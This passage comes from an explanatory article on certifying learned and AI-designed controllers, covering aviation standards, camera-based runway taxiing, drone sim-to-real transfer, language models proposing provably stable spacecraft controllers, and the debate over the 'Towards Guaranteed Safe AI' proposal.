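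The FAA is concerned that the standards committee's ARP6983/ED-324 focuses on the development process instead of the finished network. The agency wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties, such as expected error, sensitivity to small input changes and completeness of the data. The FAA's position seems stronger for controllers, because a careful process can still produce a network trained on the wrong plant. Process records are still necessary for finding out why a network failed.

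A reviewer might instead rely on a run-time monitor. Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for a company that sells such a design, interpret all the aviation frameworks as placing learned components behind an independent monitor. That overstates the agreement, since Bezzecchi and colleagues list monitors among the methods that EASA is still exploring.

### Controllers that use camera images

The controllers discussed so far receive measured quantities such as speed and angle. The relation between the true state and the measurement is simple, and engineers can describe the sensor's errors with a few numbers. A camera's image also depends on sunlight, rain, shadows, dirt on the lens and everything else in view. A closed-loop proof needs a model of all this:

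image = g(x, c),

where x is the vehicle's state and c stands for the surroundings. Nobody has a complete list of what belongs in c.

Suppose a camera measures the error in the worked example with a constant bias of 0.01, only 1 per cent of the limit. With the original correction of 0.0201, this bias has the same effect as the stronger wind in the first section, which pushed the error past the limit just after a 60-second test ended. With the stronger correction of 0.0300, the error settles at only 0.03. A stability margin in the controller can therefore compensate for a camera error, provided someone has bounded that error.

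Many proofs about vision networks allow each pixel to change by a small amount. This covers electronic noise but not a wet runway, which changes thousands of pixels together. Alur and colleagues criticize pixel-based robustness tests for the same reason and give rain and fog as examples of realistic changes.

Researchers have tried two ways to compensate for the missing model, both on a system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford University trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position and heading. They joined it to the controller, so that the combined network took only a few numbers as input and a solver could analyse it. The resulting proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it does not cover snow if the generator's training images contained none.

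In 2023, Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the vision network with a table of error probabilities measured on test images. A model checker then calculated the chance that the aircraft would leave the runway. This approach needs no model of light or weather, but the result holds only while errors occur as often as in the test images. The calculation also treats errors at successive steps as independent. If one reading in 100 is wrong and it takes five wrong readings in a row to leave the runway, independence gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ that any five given readings are all wrong. But a shadow that causes one wrong reading will probably cause the next four too, which could bring the probability close to 1 in 100.

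### From simulation to flight

Drone racing provides some of the best evidence that a controller trained in simulation can work on a real vehicle. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich and Intel reported that their drone, Swift, had beaten three human champions, winning 15 of 25 races. Swift used an onboard camera and motion sensors, and the researchers had trained its controller in a simulator using reinforcement learning.

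The researchers flew the real drone for less than a minute, measured how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulation, added these differences to the simulator and continued training. In effect, they measured part of the model gap and moved P to include the real drone.

The result shows that this correction can work very well for one vehicle on one track, but it is not evidence of safety at aviation levels. Eight of Swift's ten losses involved a collision with a gate or the other drone, and each race was short. The measured differences applied only to that drone in that room, so a damaged propeller or different lighting would have required new measurements.

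### Controllers designed by language models

A language model can help to design a controller without becoming part of it. Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, asked four language models to propose numbers for spacecraft controllers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers fixed the mathematical form in advance. For docking, the controller multiplies the state z by a table of gains K, and a second table P defines a measure of the distance from the target,

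V(z) = zᵀPz.

Each proposal contains both K and P. A program then checks that V falls at every step. If A describes how the plant moves on its own and B describes the effect of the thrusters, this requires

P − (A + BK)ᵀ P (A + BK)

to be positive definite, which means that it gives a positive number for every state except zero. (P here is a table of numbers, not the set of plants.) A successful check proves that the controller is stable in the model, with no time limit.

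In the worked example, V is simply e², and the check reduces to one subtraction. With a closed-loop factor of 0.9999, the result is

1 − (9,999/10,000)² = 19,999/100,000,000,

which is positive, so the controller passes. With 1.0001, the result is −20,001/100,000,000, and it fails. For the docking and pursuit problems, the program uses exact fractions like these, so rounding cannot change the answer. Each check takes milliseconds, while a language model needs seconds to minutes for a proposal. The best designs also received proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

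On docking and on pursuit of a manoeuvring target, the two strongest language models beat standard classical methods in every run. A classical optimiser that also chose its certificates for the objective closed most of the gap. On the third problem, spacecraft attitude control, every search method typically did worse than a hand-tuned control law.

In a docking experiment, checking during the search mattered more than the choice of proposer. Searches that kept certified candidates produced new certified designs in every run, while searches without this rule produced none. The researchers later tried to certify the 9,399 controllers from the searches without the rule and succeeded for only 2. Engineers who train a controller first and look for a proof afterwards should expect similar trouble, although the experiment covered only one problem.

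The proofs hold only for the plant models they assume. The original pursuit model used the Euler method, which moves the spacecraft through each step at the speed it had at the start. A more accurate model includes the effect of thrust during the step. With an acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared and a one-second step, the two models' positions differ by 5 centimetres per step. When Jain and colleagues switched to the more accurate model, the ranking of the best pursuit controllers changed. They also proved some designs stable under thrust limits, measurement noise and rounding, which the simplest proof leaves out.

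This approach avoids most of the certification problems with learned controllers because the installed software is a short formula, not a neural network. Engineers could verify it under DO-178C like any other control law. Jain and colleagues write that people still have to review the chosen property and the model's assumptions, since a proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem describes the intended spacecraft.

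### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a similar structure for AI systems in general. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty of safety.

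In the notation of the safety claim, the world model supplies P and the specification supplies S. Silva and Silvestre already do something close to this for a spacecraft approaching a target. The proposal is much more ambitious because, for a general AI system, P would have to include people, institutions and living organisms.

Critics object that nobody could validate such a model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that a proof is about symbols, and that its conclusions apply to the physical world only as far as the model does. He thought that for the most serious threats, neither the models nor the measurements of the starting conditions would be good enough. Proving that a new biological molecule is harmless, for example, would require an extraordinarily detailed model of the human body.

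Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied to such criticism in 2025. Supporters accept that every guarantee is relative to a model, and point out that the same is true of bridges and aircraft. A model can also allow a wide range of outcomes instead of predicting exactly what will happen, as the declared ranges do in flight control, and the proof then covers all of them. If the range is very wide, however, there may be no useful system that passes, as with any very large set P.

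Another reply is to check the model during operation and switch to a safe backup when its predictions fail. This would work in the first section's example, where after 69 seconds the designer's model predicts an error of 0.05 but the real error is 0.20. Even a rough sensor would detect the difference more than two minutes before the error reached the limit. The method is much less useful if the first sign that the model is wrong is an irreversible harm, such as the release of a pathogen.

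The analogy with aircraft holds for systems that control a plant engineers can measure. An aircraft manufacturer can test parts of its model in a wind tunnel, expand the flight envelope gradually and compare each flight with the model's prediction. Before a new AI system is released, nobody has a comparable way to test a model of how millions of people would respond to it. Supporters can reasonably begin with narrow uses such as spacecraft docking, but success there would be weak evidence that anyone can build an adequate world model for a general AI system.
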